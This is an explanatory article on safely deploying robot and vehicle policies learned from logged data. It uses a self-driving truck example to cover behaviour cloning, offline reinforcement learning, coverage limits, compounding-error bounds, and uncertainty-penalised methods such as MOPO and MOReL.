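# Safe deployment of robot and vehicle policies learned from logged data

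## How a machine learns to act from recordings

A robot or self-driving vehicle follows a policy, a rule that turns its observations into actions. Today that rule is usually a neural network. Engineers can let the machine learn a policy by trial and error, or they can train one on logged data, meaning observations, actions and outcomes recorded during past operation and fixed before learning starts. Logged data is attractive because practice on real hardware costs money and can hurt people. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, name expense as an obstacle to such practice in robotics and danger as an obstacle in autonomous driving. But once a policy trained on recordings takes control, it meets situations that nobody recorded. Safe deployment depends largely on how the policy behaves then, and on how much engineers can learn about that behavior beforehand.

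### The truck and its logs

For example, a haulage company wants one of its trucks to drive itself. The logs cover a year of driving on dry roads by its own drivers and contain no emergency stop on ice.

The state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, such as the truck's speed, position and load, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the grip of the road. Sensors measure only part of the state. For example, a camera image can't establish how well the tyres will grip. An action is what the controller does at that moment, such as setting a steering angle and a brake pressure. The engineers also define a reward, a number that scores the outcome of each step. For example, progress adds a little, harsh braking subtracts some, and a collision subtracts a great deal.

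The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole drive. Later rewards usually count for less, so the sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a collision a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as one happening now. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest possible average return. The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever was in control during the recording, in this case the drivers, though in other settings it might be an older controller.

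### Copying the drivers

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. It needs only pairs of sensor readings and driver actions from the truck's log, not rewards. For each pair, the network outputs a steering angle for the recorded image, and the training program measures how far that angle is from the driver's and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

A policy learned this way picks up the drivers' faults along with their skill. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a dataset of 1,282 hours of city driving, all done by human drivers because a log that mixes in automated driving may pass on less desirable habits. Copying also goes wrong when small errors carry the truck into positions where no driver ever put it, which lead to further errors.

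### Doing better than the drivers

Offline reinforcement learning uses the same fixed log to look for a policy that earns more reward than the behaviour policy did. It needs more information in each record, namely the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, put no particular condition on how these records are collected, so they may come from one long drive or from many separate short ones.

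Many methods work by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the estimated total future reward of taking that action and following the policy afterwards. Ernst and colleagues compute it with fitted Q iteration. A first regression learns to predict the immediate reward of each recorded state and action. In the next round, the program takes the reward in each record and adds the discount factor γ times the highest value that the first regression predicts for the next state. A new regression then learns to predict these sums. Each further round accounts for one more step of future reward. After the last round, the policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

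Suppose the truck's logs show two drivers at the same roundabout. One approaches smoothly, for a reward of 5, then pulls out late, for 3. The other brakes hard on the approach, for 2, then pulls out well, for 6. Each drive earns 8 in total. Both drives pass through the same state at the give-way line, and the best recorded continuation from there is worth 6. The second round of the calculation (with γ set to 1 for simplicity) therefore gives the smooth approach a value of 5 + 6 = 11. The resulting policy combines the smooth approach with the good exit and earns more than either driver. Levine and colleagues give the similar example of a cooking robot that could learn to make a soup of onions and carrots from recordings of one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. Behaviour cloning has no rewards in its data, so it has no basis for preferring one half of a drive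 to the other.

The weak point is the search for the best action in the next state, because it includes actions no driver took, and the regression can only guess their values. The truck's log contains no hard stops on ice. The nearest records are hard stops on dry asphalt, which went well, so the regression may assign too high a Q-value to braking hard on ice. Many methods therefore deduct an uncertainty penalty from the reward for actions whose outcomes cannot be predicted from the data.

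### What the log covers

Coverage is the degree to which the data contain the states the new policy will encounter and the actions it will choose. The truck's log contains many examples of following another vehicle on a dry motorway, but none of an emergency stop on ice. A learner confined to the log cannot try what is missing. Levine and colleagues assumed adequate coverage, and said in a footnote that they knew of no useful formal condition on a dataset that would guarantee a good policy.

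Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the data and those encountered in use. Winter causes such a shift for the truck. The policy also causes one, because it has to act differently from the drivers to outperform them, and different actions lead the truck into different states. Choosing the action with the highest Q-value worsens the problem, because the highest estimate is often the one with the largest upward error.

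Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a network called UrbanDriver to imitate only Las Vegas driving, then scored from 0 to 1 how closely its planned paths matched those of human drivers in three cities. The score was 0.91 in Las Vegas, 0.57 in Boston and 0.28 in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Their dataset also has a gap much like the truck's, because the team left out heavy rain and night driving, which would have worsened the automatic labelling of other road users.

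### Early history

Learning to drive from examples goes back to ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* describes a version that learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road images and drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau warned that a network learning from a human driver would also need examples of recovery from mistakes, which a person who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates. By 1990 the network was learning from a person at the wheel in about five minutes and driving at up to 20 miles per hour. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains that, to supply the missing examples, the program made 14 shifted and rotated copies of each camera image and corrected the steering direction for each. One network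 trained on a dirt road with a ditch on its right. On the way back, with the ditch on the left, the van swerved from side to side because the network had relied on the ditch more than on the road. Meanwhile control researchers, including Ernst and colleagues in 2005, developed batch reinforcement learning, in which the learner receives a whole set of records at once. Levine and colleagues set out the problem for deep neural networks in a 2020 tutorial, and preferred the word "offline" because "batch" had come to mean several things.

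### Tests on recordings and in simulation

In an open-loop test, engineers feed the log to the policy and compare the path it proposes with the one the driver took. The proposed path doesn't affect the next image, which comes from the log. In a closed-loop test, whether on a road or in a simulator, the policy's actions affect its next input. The truck never skidded on ice in its logs, so an open-loop test on them could never end in such a skid.

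Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank policies in opposite order. Karnchanachari and colleagues compared UrbanDriver, in all four cities of their dataset, with the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written formula that sets a car's speed from the gap to the car ahead. In the open-loop test, UrbanDriver scored 0.90 and the formula 0.30. In closed loop, among cars that repeated their recorded motion, UrbanDriver scored 0.68 and the formula 0.73. UrbanDriver's fall from 0.90 to 0.68 means little by itself, because the open-loop score measures resemblance to a human path, while the closed-loop score combines collisions, progress, speed limits and comfort. The change in ranking is more informative, since it shows that a policy can resemble a human driver from moment to moment and still drive worse than a simple formula.

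Open-loop replay also cannot reveal some trade-offs. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, found a trade-off between progress and safety when two driving policies ran in closed loop. Replay could not have shown it, because the recording fixes how far the vehicle travels along the route.

Closed-loop simulation can be non-reactive, where other road users replay their recorded motion, or reactive, where they respond to what the policy does. In non-reactive simulation, if the policy slows the truck earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind keeps following its recorded motion and runs into the truck. *NuPlan* (2021), the first description of the nuPlan benchmark, attributed most interventions in closed-loop simulation to traffic that does not react.

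Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured the effect. They ran four driving policies through the same reconstructed street scenes twice, once among replayed vehicles and once among vehicles that follow their recorded route but brake when something blocks them. Under replay, 39 to 47% of runs ended in a collision. Collisions that were not the policy's fault, nearly all of them rear-end, fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired runs once the traffic reacted. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139. Chance could explain that rise, although the abstract presents it as a finding that replay under-counts these collisions. Li and colleagues did not test whether their reactive traffic behaves like real traffic. Their simulator also does not model weather, so they could not have used it to test the truck's stop on ice.

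Some researchers still prefer replay. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but replayed traffic for testing, to avoid mixing the policy's errors with those of the traffic model. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines replayed traffic with simulated camera views, and lists unstable or unrealistic behaviour among the risks of reactive models. In nuPlan's reactive test, the Intelligent Driver Model scored 0.76, but a similar formula also drove the other cars, which Karnchanachari and colleagues concede may have given it an unfair advantage. Pedestrians and cyclists in that test still follow their logs, because the team found their behaviour too hard to model. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the formula with learned traffic, so the test's realism depends on how well the learned drivers imitate people.

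Testing a policy in both kinds of simulation at least shows whether it depends on one of them. *CaRL* (2025) reports nuPlan scores out of 100 for several policies. One that imitates drivers scored 90 among replayed cars and 83 among reactive ones. CaRL's own policy, which learned by trial and error in a simulator, scored 91.3 and 90.6. A rule-based policy scored more than 92 in both.

### Three meanings of "without live trials"

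A live trial is a run in which the new policy controls the real machine. A developer who claims not to use live trials may be referring to training, choosing between trained versions, or release.

In offline reinforcement learning, as Levine and colleagues define it, the learning program works from the log alone, and the policy does not drive until training is complete.

Choosing a policy without live trials is harder. Training rarely yields a single policy; different settings, random starting points and stopping times might leave the haulage company with twenty versions. Driving each one round a test track would take at least twenty live trials. To avoid them, the company would have to rely on off-policy evaluation, which uses data from another policy to estimate how well a new policy would perform. One standard family of estimators gives more weight to recorded drives in which the drivers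 acted as the new policy would have. Levine and colleagues warn that in many practical problems such estimates vary too much to be effective.

Releasing the truck without live trials would mean putting it into full service with no test drives, not even with a safety driver in the cab.

Research papers usually claim only that training involved no live trials. The researchers may well have run several versions on the robot and kept the best, and a policy "learned entirely from logs" may have gone through hundreds of supervised test drives during development. The distinction between learning from logs and learning from live operation is also less clear once a policy is in service, because its own driving is added to the logs used to train the next version. This is known as growing batch learning.

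## What can be proved about actions the data do not show

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose no driver in the truck's log ever braked fully in a tight bend. Imagine two worlds that differ only in what happens when the truck does this. In one it stops in its lane, and in the other the trailer swings out and the truck overturns. Because the drivers never took the action, any given log is equally likely in both worlds. From the same log, a learning algorithm produces the same policy, or the same mix of policies if it uses random numbers. It therefore can't choose full braking only in the world where that is safe, even with another ten years of logs from the same drivers.

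In the bend, the learner can at least copy the drivers' ordinary braking, which is in the log and is safe in both worlds. It then gives up whatever full braking would have gained. Suppose that, compared with ordinary braking, full braking gains 1 in the harmless world and loses 1,000 in the fatal one. A policy that brakes fully with probability p gives up 1 − p in the harmless world and loses 1,000p in the fatal one. The larger of these two losses is smallest at p = 1/1,001, where both are about 0.999, so the policy with the best worst-case guarantee gives up almost the entire gain in the harmless world.

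The emergency stop on ice is harder because the log lacks the state as well as the action, so it contains no alternative action to fall back on. The same log could have come from a world where only full braking stops the truck before a stationary queue, or from one where full braking starts a slide and only gentle braking works. A policy that brakes fully with probability p and gently otherwise crashes with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, so in at least one of them it crashes half the time or more. Only information from outside the log, such as friction measurements or the physics of tyres, can improve on that. Assuming that ice behaves like very wet asphalt would also show how to brake, but engineers can't check that assumption against the log, which is consistent with both worlds.

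Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions about unrecorded actions. Every positive theorem in this field must therefore assume some link between those actions and the recorded ones.

### How copying errors add up

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy recorded actions, but the policy's errors can compound. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the length of the drive.

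Let T be the number of steps in a drive, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability per step that the policy picks a different action from the driver's, measured in the states the drivers visited. In the worst case, one wrong action puts the truck somewhere unfamiliar and every remaining step costs 1. A mistake at the first step then costs T, and a mistake halfway through costs about T/2. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected extra cost is at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about εT²/2. It can be twice as high if the mistakes come early. For example, a policy that errs with probability εT at the first step and never afterwards still has an average error rate of ε, but its expected extra cost is εT × T = εT². If the truck instead recovered from every mistake within one step, the expected extra cost would be only εT.

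If a policy averages ε = 0.0001 mistakes per decision over T = 1,000 decisions, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the expected extra cost is 0.1 when it recovers immediately from each mistake. Without recovery, the expected extra cost can reach 100, equivalent to a 10% chance of ruining the whole drive. It is about 48 without recovery if the chance of a mistake is the same at every decision.

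Engineers can estimate ε by comparing the policy's actions with the drivers' on a held-out part of the log. The log is much less useful for estimating the consequences of a mistake, because they unfold in states the drivers avoided. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proved a milder bound of uεT, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If a driver could always straighten the truck within five steps, u would be about 5 and the bound in the example would fall from 100 to 0.5. The log provides some evidence about u where it includes gusts or small skids from which drivers recovered.

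However, the ε in this milder bound is the error rate in states that the policy itself reaches. In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' method, the policy acts, the expert gives the right action for each state it reaches, and the policy is retrained on all the data collected so far. They demonstrated it on two video games. Using DAgger on the truck would require live trials or a simulator good enough to replace them.

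Some later results are more favorable. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) restates a bound for experts who always act the same way in the same state. Up to a constant factor, the extra cost is at most T log|Π|/n, where n is the number of recorded drives and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The proof bounds the probability that a drive departs from the expert's at any point, and assigns an extra cost of T to any drive that does. For a fixed number of recorded drives, doubling their length doubles this bound, whereas εT² quadruples if ε is fixed.

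This bound requires the expert's own policy to be among the candidates. A poor fit to the log would count against that assumption, but a good fit can't confirm it for unrecorded states. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that the assumption matters a great deal. When the learner saw less than the expert had, the errors of behaviour cloning grew strongly with the length of the task. Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found little growth when the candidates could represent the expert. A policy learned from a truck driver's camera logs is in the less favorable position, because the driver can feel the tyres lose grip and no camera records that.

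### Continuous actions

The εT² bound counts each action as right or wrong. Steering angles vary continuously, so a network almost never matches the driver's angle exactly and counts as wrong at nearly every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures the size of the error instead and proves that it can grow exponentially.

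A one-dimensional example shows the main idea. Let x be the truck's sideways distance from its lane center, and suppose there are two possible worlds. Without a correction, x becomes 1.1x at the next step in the first world and −1.1x in the second. The drivers know which world they are in and cancel any deviation at once, so the log contains only x = 0 in both worlds. Near the center, a smooth policy's correction is roughly kx for some number k, so each step multiplies the deviation by k + 1.1 in the first world and by k − 1.1 in the second. No choice of k makes both factors smaller than 1.1 in size, so in at least one world a tiny initial error grows at least 117-fold within 50 steps.

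Simchowitz and colleagues' main theorem applies even to stable systems, in which disturbances die away without any control input. They built pairs of such systems with identical expert logs, where each expert's policy destabilises the other system. Suppose a learned policy is smooth, has no memory, and has the same random variation (if any) in every state. On at least one of these systems, its error in operation over T steps is then at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 131. The result covers offline reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning, because it holds however the algorithm uses the log, even if the algorithm is given the rewards. If the system itself may be unstable, as a truck is once its trailer has begun to fold, the factor becomes 2ᵀ and no algorithm or type of policy avoids it.

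A policy's error on logged data can be a misleading guide to how well it will perform. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their stable systems, a cloned policy performed worse as training went on, even though its error on held-out expert data fell. Every learned policy did worse than purely random inputs.

Engineers can use a fleet log to measure a learned policy's error on the expert's data, but not to determine how the truck responds to steering and braking in states the log doesn't contain. They can partly fill this gap with vehicle physics and track tests under a human driver. If they knew the dynamics, they could in principle restrict the learner to policies that keep the truck stable, which would prevent the error from growing exponentially.

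A suitable log can also limit how fast errors grow. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to T if the recorded states are spread smoothly over a region, the expert corrects disturbances, and both policies are smooth. Engineers could check the spread for measured quantities such as speed and lane position. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) showed how to create a useful spread by adding small random disturbances to the expert's commands during recording. The log then includes the expert's corrections, which Pomerleau supplied artificially in ALVINN by shifting camera images. The haulage company would have had to add these disturbances while its drivers were still recording.

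Zhang and colleagues also analysed action chunking, in which a policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before using new sensor readings. They proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth of errors if the system is stable without feedback. Many robot arms meet that condition because a fast low-level controller tracks the positions the policy outputs. The dry-road log does not show whether a truck on ice meets it.

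Compounding errors have been less of a problem in robot experiments than in the worst-case theorems. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), they strongly affected the best chunk length only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations. Above 200, adding data made only a modest difference. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues found in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) that chunking reduces compounding errors. But on a benchmark of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did as well as chunking or better, so committing to whole chunks and making fewer decisions can't explain the benefit there.

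The low-level controller also affects how far copying errors spread. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) derives a bound on failure for robots whose policy outputs target positions and whose controller pulls the robot towards them. The bound multiplies the error on held-out data, plus an allowance for error on new data, by how much the controller amplifies errors. A stiff, lightly damped controller can therefore fail more often than a soft, heavily damped one despite a smaller held-out error. Engineers know the controller's settings without a log, but the bound also assumes that the policy's errors are independent from step to step. That assumption is doubtful on ice, where one misjudgement of grip would affect many consecutive steps.

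### Why seeking reward makes matters worse

Picking the action with the highest estimated Q-value favors overestimated actions. Suppose that ten unlogged actions are each truly worth 0, and that the learner estimates their values with independent, normally distributed errors of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate, which averages about 1.5 even though the action is worth 0. With 100 such actions, the highest estimate averages about 2.5.

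If the data also include an action that is truly worth 1, and the learner knows its value exactly, at least one of the ten worthless actions will look better about 82% of the time. More records of the good action don't change that figure, because they don't reduce the errors on the other ten.

The error also compounds in fitted Q iteration, because each round adds γ times the highest estimate for the next state. If every state has ten such worthless actions and every round brings fresh errors of the same size, the overestimate rises towards 1.54γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this is about 152, although nothing the truck can do is worth more than 0. A learner that could practice would try the overrated action, get a poor reward and lower its estimate, but an offline learner cannot do this before the policy takes control. Engineers can compare predictions with outcomes for recorded actions, but the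 log has no outcomes for unrecorded actions, so they cannot use it to measure the errors on those.

### The coverage coefficient

*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard measure of coverage called concentrability. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that a record in the log has state s and action a. Let ν(s, a) be the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at a given step. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio ν(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all states, actions, steps and policies.

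If hard braking in a particular situation makes up one in 10,000 logged records (μ) but one in 100 of a new policy's decisions (ν), the ratio ν/μ is 100. The coefficient C is the largest such ratio across all situations and actions. Weighting each record by ν/μ turns an average over the log into an average over the policy's decisions, so the mean squared error of an estimate can grow by at most a factor of C when the policy changes. If C is 100, a mean squared error of 0.001 on the log could become 0.1 in operation. The log contains no example of the stop on ice, so μ is 0, the ratio is infinite, and the bound no longer limits the error.

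Many classical guarantees for fitted Q iteration require C to be finite over all policies. This condition is severe for a truck, because some policies drive off bridges and the log would have to include such drives.

To estimate μ, engineers can sort the records into bins by speed, gap and temperature and count the records in each bin. An empty bin for braking below freezing is clear evidence of missing coverage, but a full bin is weaker evidence of coverage because it may combine roads with very different grip. The other term in the ratio, ν, depends on where each policy would take the truck, which engineers can't fully determine from the log.

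A learner describes each state and action with numbers called features, and covering those features is a weaker condition than covering the states and actions themselves. Foster and colleagues cite a 2020 example by Amortila and others that has only two states. Its log meets a standard test of feature coverage, but even infinitely many records don't determine the best policy.

### Guarantees that use pessimism

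Pessimistic methods need far less data. Suppose the learner has an estimate of each action's value, with a margin of error that contains the true value. The learner subtracts each margin from its estimate to get a lower bound, then picks the action with the highest lower bound. The true value of the chosen action is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of any other action. Each action's lower bound is at most twice its margin below its true value. Compared with any other action, the learner's choice therefore loses at most twice that action's margin, no matter how uncertain the remaining estimates are.

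For example, suppose gentle braking has an estimated value of 5 with a margin of 0.5, and hard braking has an estimated value of 8 with a margin of 6. Subtracting the margins gives scores of 4.5 and 2, so the learner brakes gently. Its choice is guaranteed to be at most 1 worse than gentle braking, which is trivially true here because it chose gentle braking. The same guarantee would hold if it had chosen a third action that scored above 4.5. Compared with hard braking, however, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 12, because hard braking could be worth as much as 14.

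Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved the corresponding result for sequences of decisions, summing the margins over the states the best policy visits and the actions it takes. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, expressed the data requirement as a coverage coefficient for the comparison policy alone. The log therefore does not have to include drives off bridges if the comparison policy stays on the road.

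A company could compare the new policy with its own drivers, whose actions the log records. The guarantee would hold for the roads and weather in which they drove. It would not hold in winter, when the truck would encounter states missing from both the log and the comparison. It also would not ensure safety, since a policy can match the drivers' average reward and still cause rare accidents.

The guarantee also depends on the margins. With few states and actions, the learner can calculate the margin for each state-action pair from its number of records, using the widest possible margin for pairs with no records. With camera images and neural networks, engineers can test the margins on held-out records but not on unlogged actions, where pessimism relies on them most. Methods that subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward have the same problem.

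Data that cover the drivers' own policy don't remove the problem of continuous actions either. Zhang and colleagues point out that an expert's data already cover the expert's policy as fully as possible, yet learning from them can still lead to exponential errors.

### When good coverage isn't enough

Even a small coefficient C over all policies doesn't guarantee that learning is practical. Learners usually search a limited class of candidate Q-functions, such as those a particular network can represent. Realizability is the assumption that this class contains the correct Q-function. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability and a finite C together are not enough for efficient learning, and Foster and colleagues proved it.

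The construction has two actions, S states and two candidate Q-functions, one of which is right, and C is at most 16. Any algorithm with fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) records fails on at least one problem in the family, where its return falls short of the best by a fixed fraction of the maximum. For S = 10¹⁸ the cube root is a million, and a description of traffic can have far more than 10¹⁸ states. The difficulty comes from records of states that no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations with the states that matter. A log padded with unrealistic simulated records could have this fault.

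Foster and colleagues' second theorem fits the truck better because it restricts the data to mixtures of what policies can produce, and every record in a real driving log comes from some policy's driving. The number of records required is at least a constant times the smallest of three quantities: S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1 − γ)). At C = 64 the second quantity is only 4, so the theorem rules out little. At C = 640 it is about a million. The theorem therefore does not rule out efficient learning from a log with very good coverage, but a fleet log with few examples of unusual maneuvers could easily have a C in the hundreds.

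Fitted Q iteration avoids both lower bounds under a stronger assumption called completeness, which requires that for every candidate Q-function in the class, the class also contains the function that the next iteration tries to fit. Engineers can check the log for violations, since systematic errors on held-out regression targets suggest one. A good fit is evidence only about the recorded states and actions. Adding a single function to the class can break completeness, so a larger network isn't automatically safer.

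## Penalising actions whose outcomes the data cannot predict

Pessimistic methods need a margin of error for every action, including actions missing from the log. Engineers can get these margins by training a world model on the log to predict the outcomes of actions, then estimating how wrong its predictions could be. The policy then trains on outcomes simulated by the model. Without a safeguard, the policy learns to seek situations where the model predicts outcomes that are too good, just as it can learn to choose actions with overestimated Q-values.

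Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) propose model-based offline policy optimization (*MOPO*), which subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong. They prove that if the penalties are large enough, a policy's return in the penalised model never exceeds its return in reality.

### From model error to a lower bound

Let V(s) be the return that a policy would get in the real environment from state s onwards. Let G(s, a) be the average of V over the model's predicted distribution of next states after action a in state s, minus its average over the real distribution. G is positive where the model's prediction for that single step is too optimistic.

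To get from one step to a whole drive, imagine a drive that follows the model for its first j steps and reality afterwards. At j = 0 its expected return is the real return, and as j grows it approaches the return in the model. Going from j to j + 1 replaces one real step with a modelled one. This changes the expected return by γ^(j+1) times the average of G after j modelled steps. Adding up all these changes gives:

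return in the model − real return = γ × (discounted sum of G along drives in the model)

The drives in this sum are simulated in the model, so engineers can generate them without moving the truck. But G depends on V, which nobody knows, so we can only bound the size of G. If the absolute value of every reward is at most r_max, the absolute value of V is at most r_max/(1 − γ). Let D(s, a) be the model's error, defined as the sum over all next states of the absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities. D is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 for a completely wrong one. The absolute value of G is then at most D × r_max/(1 − γ).

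Now suppose engineers have an error estimator u(s, a) that is never smaller than D(s, a), for any state or action. Set λ = γ × r_max/(1 − γ), so that λu is at least as large as γ|G| everywhere, and replace the reward r with r − λu. Then:

real return ≥ discounted sum of (r − γ|G|) ≥ discounted sum of (r − λu)

All these sums are computed along drives in the model, and the last one is the policy's return in the penalised model. This return is therefore a lower bound on the real return, so training that increases it raises the guaranteed minimum.

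A second result limits how much worse the learned policy can do than any other policy. Let ε be the discounted sum of u along the other policy's drives in the model. The learned policy's real return is at most 2λε lower than the other's, just as the loss for a single action was at most twice its margin of error. On dry roads, ε should be small for the drivers' own policy, so the learned policy should do at least nearly as well as they did.

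The penalty that the proof requires can exceed any reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, λ is 99. If the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states, D is 0.02 and the penalty is 1.98 per step. Yu and colleagues also give a version that measures error as the distance between the predicted and actual next states. It can produce smaller penalties, but it requires V to change gradually from state to state, which they concede is generally impossible to verify. That assumption is doubtful for a truck braking behind a queue, where half a metre can separate a safe stop from a collision.

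### The error estimator in practice

Engineers can't check any estimator against unlogged actions, so MOPO uses an approximation based on an ensemble of several models trained on the same task. Each model predicts the next state and reward along with a standard deviation, and u is the largest of these deviations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" and treat λ as a setting to tune. Other researchers have since compared penalty weights on a walking robot.

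The standard deviation that a network predicts mainly reflects chance in the world, such as gusts of wind. The proof is about model error, which also includes uncertainty due to lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also try two other estimators in MOPO. One is the largest distance between any two networks' average predictions. The other is the standard deviation of all the networks' pooled predictions, which reflects both chance and disagreement between the networks. They also question whether an ensemble is necessary. In their tests, ensembles performed worse than a single well-calibrated model that predicts the parts of the next state one at a time, taking the earlier parts into account.

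### How MOPO performed

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 logs of three simulated running robots from D4RL, a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. Of six methods, MOPO had the highest average score on 6 of the 12 logs. It beat the same algorithm without the penalty on 11 logs, and averaged 36.7 over all 12, compared with 23.5 without the penalty. Behaviour cloning, which copies the logged actions, averaged 25.1, slightly better than training in the model without a penalty.

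The exception was a log for a one-legged hopper that contained many expert runs. MOPO scored 23.7 on it, compared with 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for behaviour cloning. MOPO was also weaker on logs from a single half-trained policy. Yu and colleagues suggest that those logs contain too little variety for the model to generalise well. The truck's log also lacks variety, because its drivers mostly did the same sensible things.

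Two further tasks required the policy to go beyond the behaviour in the data. The logs came from simulated robots learning to run forward, and the researchers recalculated the rewards for a different goal. A "half-cheetah" had to jump as it ran. MOPO earned 4,017 on average, compared with 1,809 for the best run in the log and 2,971 for the algorithm without a penalty. A four-legged "ant" had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO earned 2,531 on this task, compared with 2,312 for the best run in the log and 14 for the algorithm without a penalty.

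The margin on the ant task is small. BRAC, a method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, averaged 2,333 there, and both methods' scores varied by nearly 140 between training runs. The cheetah result is much stronger evidence that a penalised policy can improve on its data. However, the cheetah jumped under the same physics as in the recorded running, whereas ice would change how the truck responds to its brakes.

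### Three actions and a penalty

Suppose the truck comes up behind a slow tractor. It can keep its lane, overtake, or swerve past on the hard shoulder, which no driver in the log did. The table gives the model's predicted reward for each action, the estimated error u, and the reward after the penalty for three values of λ. For simplicity, each figure covers all the consequences of the action.

| Action | Predicted reward | u | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
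|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Overtake | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.42 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Unlogged swerve | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 | −3.5 |

The truck swerves when λ is below 0.625, because the penalty is too weak to prevent it. It overtakes when λ is between 0.625 and about 1.67, and stays behind the tractor when λ is higher. We can't tell from the log which weight is right, because the log contains no swerves.

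Now suppose the networks' predictions for the swerve happen to agree, so that u is 0.2 instead of 2.0. At λ = 1 the swerve scores 2.3 and has the highest score by a wide margin. If the error could be as large as 2.0, the swerve might be worth only 0.5, so the lower bound of 2.3 is false. Raising λ doesn't make the truck overtake instead, because the swerve now has both a higher reward and a lower penalty than overtaking. The truck avoids the swerve only when λ is above 15, and then it never overtakes either.

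The networks can all agree on a wrong prediction because they learn from the same log and usually have the same design. From data on dry roads, each can learn that pressing the brake pedal harder shortens the stop, and they may then all predict the same short stop on ice. A faulty sensor could also mislead them all in the same way.

### Ending the drive at a threshold

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. They measure disagreement as the largest distance between any two networks' predictions:

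disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If the estimated uncertainty about an action's outcome exceeds the threshold, the simulated drive jumps to a "HALT" state and receives a reward of −κ at every later step. Below the threshold, the action keeps its full reward.

If u in the table measured disagreement, a threshold of 1 would let the truck overtake, while a threshold of 0.3 would keep it in its lane. Models that agree on a wrong prediction do even more harm in MOReL than in MOPO. With u = 0.2, the swerve falls below both thresholds and keeps its full reward of 2.5. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes MOReL and MOPO as otherwise similar. Yu and colleagues consider MOPO's gradual penalty an advantage because a policy can take a few risky actions and return to familiar states without ending the drive.

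Kidambi and colleagues prove a bound on how far the return in MOReL's model can exceed the real return. If the model misplaces at most a share α of the probability for any action below the threshold, and the distribution of starting states is correct, the excess is at most 2γα × r_max/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, α = 0.001 and rewards between −1 and 1, this is about 20, on a scale where returns lie between −100 and 100.

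The model may also understate a policy's return, by the same amount plus a term that depends on when the policy first crosses the threshold. This term is about 73 if the policy crosses at step 100, but below 0.01 if it crosses at step 1,000. The method can therefore heavily penalise a policy that must soon pass through unfamiliar states, even if all the states beyond them are safe.

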